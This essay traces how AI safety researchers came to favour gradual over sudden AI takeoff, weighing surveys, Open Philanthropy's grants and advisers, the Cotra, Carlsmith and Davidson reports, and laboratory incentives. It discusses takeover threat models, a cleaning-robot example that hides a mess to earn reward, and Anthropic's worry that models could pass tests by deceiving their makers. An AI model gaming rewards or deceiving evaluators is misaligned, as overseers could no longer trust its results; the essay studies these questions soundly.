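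At least some people changed their minds. Most respondents to the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues reported lowering their estimate for a sudden takeover by one AI system, and few would have done so if only the membership had changed. Daniel's impression that few people he knew had changed their views can also be right if the changes were modest. Someone who goes from 30 to 15 per cent doubts the scenario both before and after, so a colleague who knows only that they doubt it will not notice the change.

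### Who joined and who left

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people were working directly to prevent an AI catastrophe, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 200 to 1,000. There seems to be no comparable count for 2015. Clarke and colleagues and Bensinger surveyed only particular organisations, so their lists cannot show how fast the field was growing. Almost everyone who described the period agrees that the field grew a great deal and that grants paid for much of the growth.

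Most new people entered the field through a few routes, each of which selected for certain skills or interests. CHAI, which opened in 2016, took doctoral students at Berkeley, who had to pass the university's ordinary admissions and then publish. AI laboratories hired people who could write and run machine-learning code. MIRI and a partner organisation ran summer programmes and workshops that favoured mathematicians and computer scientists. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which began in the winter of 2021–22, paired newcomers with established researchers, whose interests presumably influenced whom they accepted. This selection could change the mix of views on takeoff without anyone asking applicants about it, as long as people with the favoured skills tended to hold a particular view.

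Doctorates may also have selected people by their expectations, since anyone who seriously expected a sudden takeoff within five years had little reason to begin a five-year degree. This depends on whether the worry that Garfinkel and Shah remembered, about finishing a doctorate in time, was common. Daniel could recall only a joke that suggested the opposite. On a panel in 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, dodged a question about timelines by saying that there would be time to finish a doctorate.

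People with machine-learning training could mostly expect gradual AI progress even if the training changed no one's mind, because those who already expected it may have been more likely to enroll. Suppose 100 aspiring researchers expect sudden AI soon and another 100 expect gradual progress over a longer period. If 10 of the first group and 30 of the second start a doctorate in machine learning, three-quarters of the new students expect gradual progress before their training begins. Someone who looked only at their views a few years later, when they were publishing papers and advising others, could wrongly conclude that they had learned gradualism from their training.

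In November 2018 MIRI's director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new research would stay private by default. People who joined the field after that could read MIRI's older essays but little of its current work, while CHAI and the laboratories were publishing steadily. MIRI kept recruiting, and a question session from November 2019 is titled *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. But because of the secrecy, the mix of views newcomers met in public could shift even if the proportion of people holding each view had not.

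In December 2020 MIRI reported that its private research had made slow progress and that its leaders were looking for other approaches. By early 2024 it was prioritizing policy and public communication. Neither decision shows that its leaders had changed their minds about takeoff, and Yudkowsky was still defending his old view at length in late 2021.

Much less is known about who left. Some well-known departures were moves within the field. Shlegeris went from MIRI to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center. Such moves change which organisation a view is associated with, but not how many people hold it. The most relevant departures would be those of people who expected a fast takeoff and gave up on AI safety, or stopped taking part because they felt nobody listened, but these people are also the least likely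 to appear in any survey of the field.

Daniel's account suggests that people can also leave the debate while still counting as members. He thought that people with different views had in some cases mostly stopped talking to each other, and said he had shared an office for months with people whose views he considered badly wrong without ever discussing those views. Newcomers would have to seek out someone in that position to hear their arguments.

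Properly measuring how many safety researchers changed their minds would have required asking the same people the same question about takeoff several times, say in 2015, 2018 and 2021. There is no sign that anyone did this. Yearly lists of who worked in the field and who left would also help, as would fellowships' and employers' records of the applicants they rejected. Some of this evidence could still be reconstructed from public forums, where many members wrote about takeoff under their own names, sometimes years before they were paid to work on AI safety.

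## Whether funders steered belief

Most people who joined AI safety needed funding, and Open Philanthropy gave more money for this work than anyone else. It could have favoured applicants who expected gradual progress, or made grantees reluctant to disagree with that view. It could also have funded research that persuaded people on its merits. All three would have helped the slow-takeoff view spread, but only the first two would be reasons for an outsider to discount the resulting agreement.

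### The grants

| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2019 | MIRI | More than $2 million over two years |
| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | $6.3 million over three years |
| 2024, to late October | All technical AI safety work | $28 million |

22tom (2024) calculated the 2024 total in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, after spending a few hours going through Open Philanthropy's grant database. The total covers the first ten months of the year and is smaller than Open Philanthropy's single grant to OpenAI. About two-thirds of it went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Spending had peaked in 2022 and had since fallen by about 80 per cent, excluding evaluations.

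The 2017 grants gave OpenAI $10 million a year and MIRI $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the size of MIRI's grants concerned the value of its research, not Yudkowsky's disagreement with Christiano. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about that research. A participant in a later online discussion recalled that it had considered giving between $500,000 and $1.5 million and had chosen the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. By late 2017 an outside machine-learning researcher had reviewed some of MIRI's work very favourably, and Open Philanthropy more than doubled its yearly support.

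Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI mainly to gain influence. It wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. It also said it had disagreed with OpenAI's early account of the risks, especially the emphasis on distributing AI broadly. These reasons concern the quality of research and access to a leading laboratory, not the speed of takeoff.

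### The advisers

Open Philanthropy was consulting Christiano well before he published his case for slow takeoff. *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) summarises a conversation they had while Open Philanthropy was investigating AI risk. Christiano said that a funder worried about safety would probably reduce the risk by starting to fund AI work, even work that might speed AI up, because its arrival would make the field care more about safety. He also favoured bringing in more talented researchers. Open Philanthropy later did both, but the summary does not mention takeoff.

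In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that the technical advisers he had spoken with most about AI were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends. He acknowledged that they were fairly junior and did not represent AI researchers in general, so there were "risks in leaning too heavily on their thinking".

The following year a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently Wei Dai, looked up who had advised on the grants. Open Philanthropy had used four technical advisers for its MIRI grant: Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt. All four either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it. For the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy didn't seem to have consulted similarly likely critics, such as researchers who shared MIRI's approach. Two of its advisers, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI. The commenter thought this looked bad for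 a funder that ought to guard against its blind spots.

Someone replied that they were quite critical of deep learning but still thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea. They couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach and later moved towards machine learning. They agreed, though, that the public explanation of the OpenAI grant reflected poorly on Open Philanthropy. The commenter answered by naming eight other people who had written on a forum about MIRI's kind of research. Three of them had since joined MIRI but had not worked there when it received its grant.

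The criticism seems fair, since Open Philanthropy had asked people with one broad view of AI research to judge an organisation with another, and had not arranged the reverse. But people can favour machine learning without expecting a slow takeoff, and Amodei, at least, was impressed by how fast AI might improve. Karnofsky's 2016 essay also discussed the possibility that a few broadly applicable methods would bring rapid progress on a very wide range of intellectual tasks, so the funder had evidently not ruled out sudden gains.

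### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky made a much broader accusation eight years later. He said people had often asked him privately for a critique of effective altruism, and he felt guilty about giving one that its members had never had a chance to refute. He therefore published part of it in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) and asked people to correct him.

He believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists at Oxford in particular, had expected powerful AI too late and underestimated the chance that it would end in ruin. He said that they had reached these beliefs by bad reasoning, and that the beliefs "were in control of funding". He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that two reports represented its view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises. The reports were Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report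 on AI timelines, which put the median about 30 years away, and Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimated the risk at about 5 per cent.

Yudkowsky would change his mind only if he saw evidence that, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial funding, or Open Philanthropy had publicly promoted their views. He did not care whether staff had been free to disagree in discussions.

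### Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports

Cotra tried to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an effect at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She took this to mean that, if people used the AI wherever it was profitable, world output would grow about ten times as fast as before, or 20 to 30 per cent a year.

She first estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, the training would take with 2020 methods. She based her estimates on biological comparisons, or "anchors". She then assumed that better methods would gradually reduce the number needed, while cheaper hardware and bigger budgets would increase the number a developer could afford. Transformative AI becomes possible when a developer can afford the number needed.

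| Anchor | Rough idea | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Time for the need to halve | Median FLOP needed by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does while a person grows up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from very short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | A network about as complex as the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
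| Medium horizon | A brain-like network that learns from longer tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network that learns from very long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | All the computation done by evolving nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ |

The halving times apply only until methods have improved about as much as Cotra thought possible. The largest training runs of 2022 used roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest, so the final date depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets. Cotra's weights gave a median of about 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo changed the numbers he disagreed with in the same spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030.

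Yudkowsky thought this showed that people chose a date first and then looked for numbers that produced it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, although he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe. Kokotajlo had once called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about timelines. So a person could use the funder's research to argue for much shorter timelines than the funder's own, which would be harder if the funder had published only its conclusion.

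Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe into several steps, estimated the chance of each given the ones before, and multiplied. Small changes in the estimates can change the result a lot. Six steps at 60 per cent each give about 5 per cent, but six at 80 per cent give 26 per cent. Yudkowsky called this a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which someone divides an event into many stages, doubts each one a little and ends up with far too low a figure. The result is sound if the estimates are, but people easily forget that whatever made the early steps happen may also make the later ones more likely.

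Both Cotra and Carlsmith revised their estimates toward Yudkowsky's view before ChatGPT came out. Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She said her revision came mostly from thinking more and talking to people, not from events. Her colleagues may have given her better arguments, or her estimate may have followed the general mood.

Neither report is mainly about takeoff, which is a separate question from when AI arrives or how dangerous it is. Cotra's work comes closest, because the growth of 20 per cent a year in her definition is almost exactly the rate needed for the four-year doubling in Christiano's test. But an AI that went from weak to overwhelmingly powerful overnight would also meet her definition, so her date doesn't indicate whether takeoff would be slow or fast.

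### The replies

*Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* was also posted on LessWrong, where Rohin Shah apparently wrote a long reply; the writer had worked at CHAI and cited a 2019 interview with AI Impacts as their own. Shah agreed that if one had to attribute beliefs to Open Philanthropy as a whole around 2020, a median of about 30 years and a 10 per cent chance of ruin would be reasonable. But he thought these beliefs had made little difference to its technical grants.

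His explanation was that funders almost always want to act on the possibility that AI will come soon and be dangerous, because they can do more good in that case. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of powerful AI within fifteen years, and that a grant would do ten times as much good if that happened, because hardly anyone else would be ready. About 71 per cent of the grant's expected benefit then comes from a scenario the funder thinks is unlikely.

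Another commenter, apparently Buck Shlegeris, said much the same from what he knew of the staff. He had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone towards scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's figures, and that many of its staff had thought these scenarios likely anyway. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 essay, which said AI would have been a lower priority if Karnofsky had put the chance of very powerful AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or less. Shah and Shlegeris had both worked at organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, so they knew its staff but were not independent of it.

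The person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, apparently Karnofsky, also replied. In late 2021 he had thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 and a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2060. He now thought it would more likely than not arrive by about 2031. But he said he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if transformative AI were only ten, five or three years away. He also thought that doing what people with shorter timelines wanted would often have been worse, because many of them wanted to spend more on alignment research and less on policy.

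These replies weaken the claim that one forecast determined the funding. They don't show that someone with Yudkowsky's views would have made the same grants, since a person who thinks disaster is likely may want different work from someone who thinks it unlikely but wants to guard against it. Yudkowsky answered that a funder who says AI is probably far off and probably safe, but wants some papers just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. He blamed both selection and researchers' knowledge of where their money came from, and had no estimate of how much each contributed.

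The Oxford part of the charge held up less well. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, told Yudkowsky that in 2017 he had asked some of its well-known staff, not including Bostrom, when they expected artificial general intelligence. Each drew a curve of probability over time without seeing anyone else's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle estimate was 2034, only 17 years away. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered that some leading safety researchers were arguing for five-year timelines in 2017, and that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report later did.

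The eight people's answers help date the change in views about takeoff, although a colleague chose the eight, so they are not a survey, and they did not control Open Philanthropy's money. In 2017 Max Daniel was hearing that a new view had replaced the older model of a sudden takeoff. If some of the institute's best-known staff then expected powerful AI within 17 years, the new view can't simply have followed from a belief that AI was far away.

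Open Philanthropy's publications may also have understated how seriously the people around it took short timelines, since some of its close advisers reportedly discussed them only in confidence.

### Whether the funder rewarded flattery

Yudkowsky suggested that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. They had badly underestimated AI progress. Another participant objected that the superforecasters had disagreed with the funder. Cotra's 2020 report predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest run of 2050 to cost only $300 million. If they had wanted to please Open Philanthropy, they should have predicted much faster progress.

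Yudkowsky replied that the funder might have wanted this kind of disagreement, because it made the funder look open-minded without pushing it towards a more alarming view. He pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for challenges to its opinions. He said it gave all the money to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 entries, with prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. The titles mostly fit Yudkowsky's description. One essay argued that financial markets were not expecting powerful AI within 30 years, and another put the chance of an AI deceiving its makers by default below 1 per cent. Open Philanthropy awarded Quintin Pope $50,000, one of two first prizes, for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is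 the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour will not. Pope was therefore attacking a version of the argument from chimpanzees and humans.

Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a view they rejected. The prizes can't show bias unless we know how many good entries argued the other way. Few people outside AI safety thought the danger was greater than Open Philanthropy did, so most challengers would naturally have come from the more sceptical side. Slow takeoff had also become popular long before the contest took place in 2023.

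The forecasting tournament is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's theory than the contest. According to Schukraft, Open Philanthropy did not specifically fund the tournament, which ended in October 2022. Two months later it recommended the $6.3 million for the organisers' future work, and in 2023 it also gave them a $75,000 prize for the best recent challenge to its views. The organisers could have hoped for such money, but the theory is very hard to test if both agreeing and disagreeing with a funder count as flattery. Yudkowsky accepted that he should give somewhat more weight to the simpler explanation that the superforecasters were honestly wrong about AI.

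### Davidson's model of a fast, continuous takeoff

Open Philanthropy's most substantial work on takeoff was a report by Tom Davidson, published in January 2023. Davidson took Cotra's approach and added a feedback loop in which AI systems help with the research that produces better AI systems. From this he forecast about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs and AI that could do all of them.

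He measured AI systems by effective compute, the computation used to train them adjusted for improvements in software. From several rough comparisons, he guessed that the more capable AI would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as the less capable one, most likely about ten thousand times as much. He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year for a while, so a ten-thousandfold increase would take about four years at a steady pace. He lowered his central estimate to three years because he expected investors to put in more money as AI became more impressive, and AI systems to do more of the research.

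Davidson roughly calculated how strong the second effect could become. In his example, 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 years of work. By the time AI can do everything a human researcher can, the easy improvements will be gone, so he assumed that a doubling would take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million years. If training such an AI takes 10³² FLOP over four months, a tenth of the computers used to train it could then run about 100 million copies. If the copies could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in about two weeks, but Davidson's estimate was about a month.

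The copies may get in one another's way, or wait for chip factories and long training runs. Davidson represented these bottlenecks with a standard economic formula for how far one input can replace another. He ran the model many times with different values for its uncertain numbers. Changing one of these values usually moves the dates, but the intelligence explosion still happens in the model.

Progress in this model is continuous, but it might not count as slow by Christiano's test, because Davidson's whole interval is shorter than the four-year doubling the test requires. It could still pass if the economy grew a lot before AI could do 20 per cent of tasks, or if companies took time to put AI to use. A funder that wanted to reassure people would probably not have chosen this forecast.

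Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, according to a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* by an engineer who had worked on the model. The engineer wrote that Davidson spent the next year adding features and answering feedback, and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT. This matters to Yudkowsky's charge because the report was published two months after ChatGPT, which could suggest that Open Philanthropy released a report on fast progress only once that idea had become respectable. Shah added that a large, badly run organisation could not have noticed the change in mood, reversed its strategy and polished a long report in two months.

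This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was paying for work on rapid takeoff before it became fashionable. But Yudkowsky had asked about public promotion as well as money, and this doesn't show that people outside the organization had heard the argument. The model also couldn't test the oldest disagreement, because Davidson assumed that ability increases steadily with effective compute, whereas MIRI thought somebody might find a method so much better that calculations about compute would stop mattering. Davidson acknowledged the difference, but largely assumed in the report that this wouldn't happen.

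### What the money probably did

Open Philanthropy's grants probably did affect who worked in the field. It gave far more to OpenAI than to MIRI, so its grants could have raised the share of people in the field who expected a slow takeoff, in the same way as the laboratories' hiring.

The effect may have been modest. Suppose 50 applicants work on machine learning and 50 on MIRI's kind of theory, and that 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second expect a slow takeoff. If the funder supports 20 from the first group and 10 from the second, 67 per cent of those funded expect a slow takeoff, compared with 60 per cent of all applicants. Such selection would have to be much stronger, or continue for many years, to reverse the majority view by itself.

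The reasoning that Shah and Shlegeris described could also have steered money towards work on slow takeoff without anyone thinking slow takeoff more likely. A funder that focuses on scenarios where it can do the most good has a reason to favour slow takeoffs, because they give researchers weaker systems to practise on. It might then fund many projects that make sense only in a slow takeoff, and newcomers might mistake the popularity of those projects for a forecast. Nobody in the 2025 discussion said that Open Philanthropy had reasoned about takeoff this way, but its approach to timelines makes it plausible.

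There is little evidence that Open Philanthropy rewarded people for agreeing with it about takeoff. The most direct testimony is Yudkowsky's memory of what its staff told him, but that concerned timelines and risk rather than takeoff. MIRI's funding also rose after 2016, even though its leaders openly rejected the gradual view. Shah remembered that while he was at CHAI, he asked an Open Philanthropy employee for their opinion on some question. The employee refused to answer because they didn't want grantees adapting their views to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues would not simply have copied the answer.

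That employee evidently thought the danger was real, and people can adapt without anyone asking them to. Shah accepted that some communities had deferred a great deal to Open Philanthropy, but guessed they did so mostly because they thought its staff reasoned well. He thought people on LessWrong deferred to Yudkowsky for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky attributed Open Philanthropy's opinions to fear of contemptuous looks from people it cared about, so on his account money helped to spread those opinions but did not create them.

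Open Philanthropy paid for research that influenced people. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who disagreed with parts of Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports at the time, saw them as honest attempts to work things out in public. He admitted that Cotra and Carlsmith working for a big funder complicated matters, but thought this mattered less than having anyone discuss the questions in such detail. Readers could check the assumptions, and some, like Kokotajlo, rejected the numbers.

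But this research came too late to have started the move towards slow takeoff. Cotra's report dates from 2020, Carlsmith's from 2021 and Davidson's from 2023, all after Christiano's essay. The reports could have had more influence on people who entered the field after 2020. Those newcomers found long, careful studies that treated AI progress as a smooth function of compute, while MIRI was keeping most of its research private.

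## Whether laboratory jobs and workable experiments favoured the view

Several of the people who advised Open Philanthropy or took its grants went on to work at AI companies. A job there could have made gradualism attractive for two reasons. A company that sells AI can more easily justify releasing one system after another if it learns from each release how to make the next one safe. The people who run its safety experiments also have a scientific reason to favour gradualism, because results from today's models are much more useful if later models resemble them. This second reason can also appeal to university researchers who have no financial stake in an AI company.

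### How safety research moved into the laboratories

In 2013 few people worked on AI safety for a company. That October, as MIRI (2014) reported, Yudkowsky and a colleague discussed MIRI's strategy with three critics from effective altruism, none of whom worked for an AI company. They were Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics.

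OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research questions for machine-learning researchers. Amodei, then at Google, soon moved to OpenAI, and Christiano joined him there in 2017. DeepMind was building a safety team in the same years. In late 2020 and early 2021 a group that included Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Comparable yearly figures for the size of these teams are hard to find, so the dates show when safety researchers began moving into laboratories but not how quickly their numbers grew.

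Gradualism was useful to OpenAI before it had anything to sell. Its founders wanted to spread the benefits of AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) answered with a parable in which well-meaning elites stop any one country from monopolising atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building one. A device with a small mistake in it blows up half the world, and the other half is gone within a week. The objection is very strong if AI fails catastrophically, but much weaker if early systems fail in small ways that people can correct.

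### The commercial appeal

According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive in a single "discontinuous moment", when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that is right, the only way to prepare is to treat today's weak systems as though they were dangerous, and OpenAI says this is why it at first withheld GPT-2 in 2019. It now takes the gradualist view that the first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, a company makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

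The change of view therefore turned a reason to withhold products into a reason to release them. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* says the new approach fits OpenAI's commercial strategy well.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made the case at length in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls a gradual transition "better than a sudden one" because it gives people and governments time to see what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulations. The company hoped to avoid having "one shot to get it right" by releasing weaker versions first. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* restates the argument as the claim that people prepare better when they have concrete AIs to think about.

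Altman added that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. But he expected the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", even if it started slowly.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post by two people with no connection to OpenAI, tries to make the strongest case that hurrying now could slow things down later. The argument relies heavily on compute overhang, computing power that developers could use but have not yet used. Anthropic guessed in 2023 that the compute used to train the largest models might grow a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. If developers stopped for three years while chips and money kept accumulating at that rate, the next model could use 64 times as much compute as the last one, an increase that steady development would have spread over three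 smaller steps.

The post gives other reasons for going early. In 2023 only a handful of laboratories led the field, all Western and most openly concerned about AI risk, so they might agree to slow down more easily than a larger group could later. Researchers and regulators would also learn and accomplish more in a month during takeoff, with powerful systems to study, than in a month beforehand. The two writers did not fully accept the case, but they found it stronger than they had expected.

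One reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. The post's defenders largely conceded this. Another reader tried to work out what a company should do when it doesn't know which world it is in. If the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, the reader guessed, humanity has no chance of surviving if companies speed up and a 1 per cent chance if they don't. If overhangs matter a lot and alignment is only tricky, speeding up raises the chance from 5 to 50 per cent. If both worlds are equally likely, these guesses give humanity a 25 per cent chance if companies speed up and 3 per cent if they hold back.

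Nearly all of that advantage comes from the guess that speeding up makes survival ten times as likely in the second world. If speeding up instead lowered the chance of survival from 20 to 10 per cent in the first world and raised it from 50 to 55 per cent in the second, holding back would be slightly better, with a 35 per cent chance overall against 32.5. People who want to build AI quickly and people who want to stop can therefore both find plausible numbers to support their position.

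A third reader guessed that a pause would gain about six months at the current level of AI and lose about three months later on. By that estimate, a pause would be worthwhile unless time during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as time now. Someone else in the discussion guessed that time during takeoff would be ten times as valuable for alignment research.

Gradualism alone also doesn't justify selling a product. A company can learn a lot by studying a model privately, and a successful release attracts competitors. A commenter on *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum copy of the statement, thought ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, making it harder for them to coordinate. The commenter would not have been surprised if the argument merely rationalised what Altman already wanted to do. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Altman thanked for reviewing a draft,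 apparently told him much the same. Soares wrote that repeated deployment struck him as a rationalisation for continuing the fun work of making AI more capable, and that it would not smooth out the sharp changes he expected.

A company can believe in learning from experiments on its models and still decide against releasing them, as Anthropic did for a while. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes safety research that depends on learning from each model in turn. Yet the company trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for research rather than release it. The delay was short, and Anthropic began to deploy Claude once other companies' progress had narrowed the gap between Claude and the best public systems.

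If OpenAI held its view sincerely, it should also have accepted the inconvenient consequences, and in its public statements it did. Altman wrote that laboratories would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and he and two colleagues later suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. But in February 2024, after the press reported that he hoped to raise trillions of dollars for chip production, a critic argued that his ambitions undercut this strategy. A sudden increase in the supply of chips could cause the jump in capabilities he had said he wanted to avoid.

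OpenAI's argument came too late to have started the shift among safety researchers. Altman published it five years after Christiano's essay, and OpenAI says it still expected a discontinuity when it withheld GPT-2. Christiano was working there at the time and had already argued publicly for slow takeoff. Gradualism seems to have been common among safety researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, before it became company policy.

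The commercial version also did not persuade everyone who heard it. One person who explained the case for short timelines and slow takeoff to effective altruists several times in 2023 reported that they tended to find it weak and to assume it came from motivated reasoning. Many of them presumably thought a gradual takeoff likely but still did not accept it as a reason for companies to hurry.

### The appeal of workable experiments

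The scientific attraction is older. Participants in the 2013 conversation disagreed about how to interest academics in safety. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a plain English description of a problem would be enough, because researchers know how to formalise a problem they understand. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to define a problem so precisely that it was 50 or 80 per cent solved before anyone else could take it on.

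*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in effect tested Amodei and Steinhardt's opinion. It described five problems using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases. It might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, since its reward depends on not seeing any mess. It might need more human feedback than people have time to give, damage something while trying out new strategies, or behave badly in a building unlike the ones it trained in. A researcher can build small versions of all five problems and measure whether a proposed solution works.

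None of the five problems requires a slow takeoff, and a cleaning robot could have any of them even if superintelligence never arrived. That made the list useful to people who disagreed about takeoff. But anyone who hopes that solving these problems will also prevent a catastrophe has to assume the lessons will carry over to much more powerful systems.

The following year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, published a method that deals with the third problem. A person watches pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour and says which is better. A second system learns to predict these choices, and the AI trains on those predictions. With about 900 such judgements, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to write as a formula. OpenAI later used the approach to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and then to build ChatGPT.

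So the same technique gave researchers publishable results and the company a better product. Anthropic acknowledges that people in AI safety often argue over whether this work "really" was safety research, and says that it was. The cancer laboratories Fujimura studied took up a theory that came with standard techniques, and something similar may have happened in AI safety. Once experiments on existing models were producing papers and jobs, it was comfortable to expect a future in which those experiments mattered.

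Experiments on today's models are more useful if takeoff is gradual. Suppose a lesson learned from them has an 80 per cent chance of holding for very powerful AI if takeoff is gradual, but only a 10 per cent chance if it is sudden. A researcher who is 70 per cent confident in a gradual takeoff should think the lesson has a 59 per cent chance of holding. One who is only 20 per cent confident should put it at 24 per cent, and might reasonably decide to work on something else. Researchers who have spent years on such experiments therefore have a reason to hope that takeoff will be gradual.

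In the edited transcript from MIRI (2013), Yudkowsky explained why he thought the lessons might not carry over. He accepted that if 1,000 draws from a barrel all succeed, the next draw has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, but only if it comes from the same barrel. He argued that a superintelligent AI would be in a situation that nobody could test beforehand, and that if it also rewrote its own code, each change could permanently alter its aims. He was fairly relaxed about the learning algorithms of the day, but said he would be much more worried about the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon.

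Amodei replied that people would build many pieces of such a system before they built the whole, and could test those pieces "as much as you want". He also thought an AI whose plans went wrong gradually would be much less dangerous than one that gave good advice until it made a single catastrophic recommendation. The two men agreed on what testing can do but disagreed about how different the final system would be from the ones people had tested.

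In a statement ten years later, Anthropic concedes part of Yudkowsky's point, warning that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists. Anthropic expects its models to pass even very hard tests if its methods work as hoped, but they could pass either because they are safe or because they are deceiving their makers. It hopes to tell these cases apart by examining the models' internal workings.

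Anthropic's reason for building large models also fits poorly with a simple belief in smooth progress. If small models reliably showed how large ones behave, researchers could do their safety work cheaply at a university. The company says they can't, partly because large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly and unpredictably. But if every new model were completely unlike the last, experiments on the best current model would be useless too. The case for a safety laboratory training frontier models therefore depends on progress being smooth enough that this year's model is informative about next year's, but uneven enough that last year's model is not.

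That may well be how AI progresses, and Anthropic had seen some abrupt changes in its own experiments. But it is also the only pattern that makes such a company necessary. *The Checklist*, a plan for AI safety written from inside Anthropic, lists keeping up with the frontier among its first tasks, because the company's ability to do safety work depends on it.

### What people thought before they joined

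If jobs created the belief, people should have become gradualists after they were hired. There is some record of what a few prominent people thought before and after they were hired.

| Person | Before joining | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | In 2013, suggests that people could test an AI's parts in advance | Leads a company that relies on experiments, but expects very rapid progress |
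| Paul Christiano | By mid-2016, Max Daniel finds his general position already in circulation | Joins OpenAI in 2017 and publishes *Takeoff speeds* in 2018 |
| Rohin Shah | In 2019, expects researchers to fix problems as they appear | Moves to DeepMind; in 2021, still thinks a jump near human level unlikely |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | In 2020, argues that people have become too confident of slow takeoff | Works at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and still expects a fast takeoff when he leaves |
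| Sam Altman | In 2015, thinks progress could suddenly "go vertical" | In 2023, argues for short timelines and a slow takeoff |

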